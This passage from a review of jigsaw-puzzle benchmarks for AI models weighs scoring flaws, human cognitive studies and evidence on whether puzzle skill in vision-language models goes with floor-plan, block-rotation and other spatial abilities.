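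The scoring may exaggerate the failure. For GPT Image 2.6, the gaps were often only a few pixels wide or filled with shadow, so the program counted several tiles as one. It found exactly nine tiles in only 47% of the pictures, and in those the generator got 27% of the way to an exact cut, which is better but still poor. A generator might also draw strips across the photograph instead of moving the tiles apart. Each tile then shows slightly less than its cell, and the program treats the content as slightly too large. In Lin and Wang's tests with jigsaw pieces, shrinking the content by a tenth lowered the nine-piece score from 0.92 to 0.72. Such errors can account for part of the loss, but not for scores near 0.3.

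A larger problem is that the score barely separates some near misses from complete failure. When a program shrank the content of each of nine pieces to half size, with the right region still in the middle, the score was 0.46. Pieces from a different scene scored 0.43. A generator that chose roughly the right region for each piece but zoomed out too far would therefore score almost as low as one that ignored the photograph. Such pieces would not make a working puzzle, so the generators do fail at the task, but it is less certain that they can't match parts of the scene to the right pieces.

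Lin and Wang acknowledge that GJBench's main limit is that it measures the images a generator produces, which don't reveal how the generator represents the scene internally. With a commercial system, they can't tell whether the image generator ignored the photograph or an earlier stage rewrote the request, as happened with FLUX 3 Image Klein.

The reconstruction score also needs a photograph to compare with. In the hardest version of the task, the generator invents the scene from text alone, so GJBench grades only the number of pieces and their outlines. Lin and Wang suggest using Pomeranz and colleagues' best-buddies check for these puzzles, since it needs no original.

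## Does puzzle skill go with other spatial skills?

The tests so far measure how well a model assembles, completes or draws puzzles. The scores are mainly useful if models that do well on jigsaws also do well on other spatial tasks, such as working out a floor plan from photographs. Psychologists have asked whether the same is true of people.

### Puzzles and other abilities in people

Fissler, Küster and colleagues (2018), in *Jigsaw Puzzling Taps Multiple Cognitive Abilities*, tested 100 healthy adults aged 50 or over who had finished fewer than five jigsaws in the previous five years. They timed each person on a 40-piece puzzle and measured skill as the average time per connected piece. The participants also took standard tests of eight abilities: visual perception, copying a figure, mental rotation, processing speed, mental flexibility, working memory, reasoning, and remembering a figure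 seen earlier.

Puzzle skill correlated with each of the eight at 0.45 or higher, and with their average at 0.80. That is a very strong correlation for psychological tests, and measurement error probably hides part of it. Both measures have a reliability of 0.90, so without noise the correlation would be about

0.80 ÷ √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.89.

It is less clear that the link is specifically spatial. Older people tend to be slower at most timed tasks, and this correlation is not adjusted for age. None of the eight tests measures anything like vocabulary, so puzzle skill might go with general mental ability as much as with spatial ability.

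Fissler and colleagues then randomly assigned 52 of the participants to do jigsaws for at least an hour a day on 30 days, and the other 48 to a comparison group. Both groups received advice on keeping the mind healthy. The puzzle group connected an average of 3,589 pieces each over 49 hours. Compared with the other group, they improved at jigsaws by 0.38 standard deviations, but their average on the eight abilities changed by −0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.10. So if a month of puzzles helps with anything else, the benefit is small. The puzzle maker Ravensburger funded the project, which makes this unfavorable result easier to believe.

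Within the puzzle group, people who connected more pieces improved more on the eight abilities, but this link appeared only after adjusting for their starting scores. The researchers estimate from this that a medium-sized benefit would take about 9,100 connected pieces. They did not assign people in the group to do more or fewer puzzles, so the estimate is speculative.

These results help interpret the evidence on models, because the same people showed a strong correlation between tasks but no transfer. If training a model on one spatial task fails to improve another, the two tasks may still draw on the same ability, which the training did not change. A correlation between two tasks also doesn't mean that practising one will help with the other.

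Clinicians have long used puzzle-like tasks to detect problems with vision and spatial organisation after brain damage. The Hooper Visual Organization Test, from the 1950s, has 30 line drawings of objects cut into scattered pieces. The patient names each object but never places a piece, so the test mostly covers the content cue. A patient who has trouble finding words can also fail it without any spatial problem, much as a model can fail a jigsaw by giving its answer in the wrong format.

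The Minnesota Paper Form Board, a test from 1941, shows the separate parts of a flat figure, with no picture on them, and the test taker picks the whole figure they make. According to *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024), the leading models of the time were near chance on this test and on mental rotation. They did much better on some tests of attention and working memory, especially when the researchers presented those tests as text. These results leave unclear whether models fail spatial tasks because they can't reason about space or because they can't read the image.

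### The same puzzle as text and as pictures

*iVISPAR* (Mayer, Ballout and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by giving models the same puzzle in three formats. Coloured shapes, such as a green cube or a blue sphere, stand on a 4×4 board with some empty cells. The model gets the current board and the goal, and has 20 moves to make them match, moving one shape by one cell each time. The 300 boards have 2 to 11 shapes, and their shortest solutions take 2 to 11 moves.

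Each board comes as text, as a flat picture from above and as a 3D rendering. The table gives the share of boards each model solved.

| Model | Text | Flat picture | 3D picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.3% | 89.7% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.3% | 47.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 37.3% | 9.3% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 19.3% | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 22.7% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
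| Qwen2-VL-72B | 15.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

All three formats require the same moves, so a model can plan at least as many boards as it solves in its best format. Any lower score in another format comes from errors in reading the board. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can plan at least 90% of the boards, so nearly all its failures on 3D pictures come from misreading the scene. The three open models, at the bottom of the table, lose most of their score when the board is shown as a picture.

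Text boards test more than planning, though. GPT-4o solved 37% of the boards from flat pictures and 6% from text, so reading a board from text must be difficult in itself. The same caution applies to VisGym, where GPT-5 did better on most of the puzzles that the researchers had redrawn in text characters. A model that scores higher on text than on pictures has trouble seeing, but one that scores low on text may still be able to plan.

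Models also failed in different ways with pictures than with text. With pictures, they did worse as the number of shapes grew. With text, the number of shapes made little difference, but models struggled when solutions were long. That makes sense if a model has to find each shape in a picture, whereas the text already states where everything is.

All six models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, and the gaps between formats may be too. The puzzle also has little in common with a jigsaw. The goal is visible and the shapes have no edges to compare, so the model only has to find each piece and keep track of where it goes. But jigsaws require that too, and models may lose many of their points there. In JigShape, with the positions of 60 of the 64 pieces already known, models still could not place the last four.

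*MentisOculi* (2026) includes a sliding puzzle made from a cut-up photograph, which is closer to a jigsaw. Failures on it are harder to interpret because the model could have gone wrong in matching the tiles, finding them or planning the moves.

### Naming a shuffled picture

One reason models might misread arrangements is that their image networks never needed them to recognize objects. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, cut photographs into blocks, shuffled the blocks, and tested whether trained networks could still name the object. Vision transformers held up better than a convolutional network. A shuffled photograph of a dog still shows fur, a nose and ears, and a network that has learned to name objects from such parts can mostly ignore where they are.

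This is an old result about networks trained on labels, and it doesn't mean that position information is missing. A network can encode where things are without using that information to name them. In Shen and colleagues' test, the frozen features of MoCo v3 were enough to solve most of the puzzles.

The result explains why good object recognition doesn't reliably predict puzzle skill. Alali and Ben-Shahar found that networks trained on labels or captions were much worse than MAE at finding neighbouring pieces. Vision-language models often use an image network trained on captions. LLaVA-OneVision, which does, solved 22.7% of the iVISPAR boards given as text and 1.3% of those given as flat pictures. One model isn't enough to establish that caption training caused the gap, and Qwen2-VL, which has a different image network, did just as badly.

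### Training on one spatial task

If spatial tasks draw on a common ability, training on one might improve the others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PURESPACE* with pictures of stepped blocks. In the rotation task, the solver picks the picture that shows the same block turned by 45 degrees. In the projection task, it picks the view from above, and in the completion task, it picks the piece that would turn the block into a full cube. Every question has four options. Sixteen people averaged 97% on the easy questions and 94% on the hard ones.

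The best vision-language models averaged 38.6% on the easy questions (GPT-5) and 44.5% on the hard ones (GPT-4o). Oddly, GPT-4o did worse on the easy questions, averaging 36.3%, perhaps because the hard ones allow a shortcut. Each wrong option on the hard questions is the correct object with one corner moved, so it differs from the correct option in one corner but usually differs from another wrong option in two. A model can therefore beat guessing by picking the option most like the others, without using the block in the question.

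Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on each task and tested it on all three. These are the scores on the hard questions, where chance is 25%.

| Trained on | Rotation | Projection | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.0% | 21.2% | 27.1% |
| Projection | 23.2% | 99.8% | 67.1% |
| Completion | 25.9% | 17.8% | 98.5% |

They conclude that the networks fall to chance on unfamiliar tasks because they learned patterns specific to the task they were trained on. Five of the six transfer scores fit that conclusion, but the network trained on projection scored 67.1% on completion, far above chance. This is probably because a view from above shows the outline of every level of the block, and the missing piece has matching outlines. It looks like transfer between two tasks that share a cue. The network trained on completion did not transfer to projection, so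 it presumably relied on something else.

The test is also harsh because the network receives no question text and always picks the option whose features are closest to those of the block. A network trained on rotation therefore gets no signal that the task has changed from matching the same object to finding a missing piece. Its 21% on projection is more informative, because the view from above does show the same object. Freezing the features and retraining a small final layer for each task, as researchers did with puzzle networks from 2016, would have been a fairer test of what the features contain.

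Training vision-language models on spatial tasks hasn't produced a general skill either. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) found that models fine-tuned for spatial tasks scored 25.7% to 29.1% across 16 question types, where guessing gets 25.9% and people get 87.2%. Every general-purpose model did better. On questions about how things are attached, two of the fine-tuned models scored 13.4% and 9.3%. Scores that low suggest systematic mistakes or unusable answers, not only a lack of knowledge.

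*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) gives models spatial questions entirely in text. Specialised models also did no better on these than general ones of the same size, and often did worse. The paper suggests that the training data may be too narrow, or that the training may have damaged the models' general language skills. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they fine-tuned a model only on the correct orders of puzzle pieces.

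Some specialised models do improve, but unevenly. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), the specialised model SpaceR scored 53.2% on the reasoning tasks, compared with 56.6% for GPT-5.4, but 37.4% on the interaction tasks, compared with 69.7%. In *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), open models did very badly even after spatial training, and only models that reason before answering came close to human performance.

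Specialised models are often small and built on older models, so comparing them with the best general models doesn't isolate the effect of specialised training. It is more useful to compare a model before and after that training. For jigsaw training, this comparison shows gains of about three points on outside tests, and the gains are no larger on spatial questions than on questions about fine detail.

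### Seeing, turning and comparing

Li, Zhang and colleagues also built a system that answers their block questions in steps. A trained network converts the picture into a list of the block's heights and corners. A language model identifies which view the question requires, and a drawing program renders the block in that view. The vision-language model only has to pick the option that looks most like the rendering. With this help, GPT-4o's score rose from 36.3% to 97.4% on the easy questions and from 44.5% to 87.6% on the hard ones.

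They conclude that the models' problem is seeing and not reasoning. But the drawing program also turns the block, which people do in their heads. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can compare two pictures once other programs have done the seeing and the turning. GPT-4.1 also only had to compare pictures when Zou and colleagues pasted both candidate pieces into the puzzle for it. Giving GPT-4o the list of heights and corners without the rendering would have isolated the effect of seeing.

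### Floor plans and furniture

Models have improved quickly on some spatial tasks that resemble everyday work. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of the interior. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes between them. A random answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as humans, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.497. People did only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the tie is approximate.

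Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity of the connections between rooms, which is the number of connections in both plans divided by the number in either. If an apartment has five connections and the agent draws five, four of them correct, the similarity is 4 ÷ (5 + 5 − 4) = 0.67. The rest of the score covers the number of doors per room, how densely the rooms connect, the numbers of rooms and doors, and orientation. The agents have to draw the relative sizes of the rooms, but none of the six measures covers size.

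A rotated or mirrored plan gets the same score as the original, whereas a mirrored jigsaw would lose most or all of its piece accuracy. So Blueprint-Bench 2 mostly tests whether an agent can work out which rooms connect by recognising the same door or sofa in several photographs. This is closer to adjacency accuracy than to exact placement, and it doesn't involve seams.

Epoch AI's Furniture Assembly Benchmark has 60 photographs of IKEA furniture that someone deliberately built wrong, and the model has to find each mistake by comparing the photograph with the assembly instructions, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率* (2026). gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got about 80% right, while the best model in November 2025 got 28%. With 60 photographs, a score of 80% is uncertain by about ten points either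 way, much less than the 52-point gain.

The furniture test resembles a jigsaw solved with the finished picture in view, because the instructions show what the result should look like. Unlike a jigsaw, it also requires the model to relate a flat drawing to a photograph taken from another angle.

GPT-6 Astra comes close to human performance on floor plans and finds most of the furniture mistakes, yet it almost never solved the 5×5 museum puzzles with worn edges that Wang and colleagues gave it. A model's failure on a hard jigsaw is therefore a poor reason to expect it to fail on floor plans or furniture. The contrast doesn't prove that the skills are separate, because those puzzles may be very hard for people too.

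### What a common ability would look like

The obvious evidence for a common spatial ability would be that models with high jigsaw scores also have high scores on other spatial tests. As with Lyu and colleagues' five puzzle tasks, though, the correlation has to hold among models of similar general ability. Let r(J,S) be the correlation between a jigsaw test and another spatial test, and let r(J,G) and r(S,G) be their correlations with a general benchmark. What remains after removing general ability is the partial correlation

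[r(J,S) − r(J,G) × r(S,G)] ÷ √[(1 − r(J,G)²)(1 − r(S,G)²)].

If the two spatial tests correlate at a seemingly strong 0.7, and each correlates at 0.8 with the general benchmark, their partial correlation controlling for that benchmark is only (0.7 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36 = 0.17. Distinguishing a value that small from zero would take about 140 models, and Lyu and colleagues tested 24.

Almost no models have published scores on both a hard jigsaw and another spatial test. Three appear in both JigShape and Blueprint-Bench 2, if Grok 4.2 and Grok 4.20 are the same model. GPT-5.5 did far better than the other two on both, placing 69.7% of the pieces in 4×4 puzzles and scoring 0.362 on floor plans. Grok placed 12.0% and scored zero on floor plans, while Claude Opus 4.8 placed 8.5% and scored 0.145. The two tests may draw on a common ability, or GPT-5.5 may just be a better model overall.

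A model's scores often differ from one spatial test to another. *LRR-Bench* (2025) found no model that was best across all its spatial tasks, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that success on a simple mental rotation test did not carry over to other spatial tasks. Both papers tested older models, and differences in test format can cause these gaps as easily as differences in ability.

Shared errors may be better evidence than shared scores of a link between puzzle skill and other spatial skills. In *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), which covers 22 tasks, the most common failure was geometry that looked right in each part but broke the constraints on the whole. Jigsaw models fail in the same way. In JigShape, the fine-tuned Gemma model put tabs into blanks but joined the wrong pieces. All three model families in *Spatial Competence Benchmark* were most accurate on questions about basic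 spatial facts, less accurate on construction tasks and least accurate on planning, and no model exceeded 57.6% overall.

This is the best sign so far that jigsaws and other spatial tasks share a difficulty, but that difficulty may not be spatial. A model that can't satisfy many constraints at once would also have trouble with a school timetable. Giving the same models both jigsaws and timetabling problems would test this.
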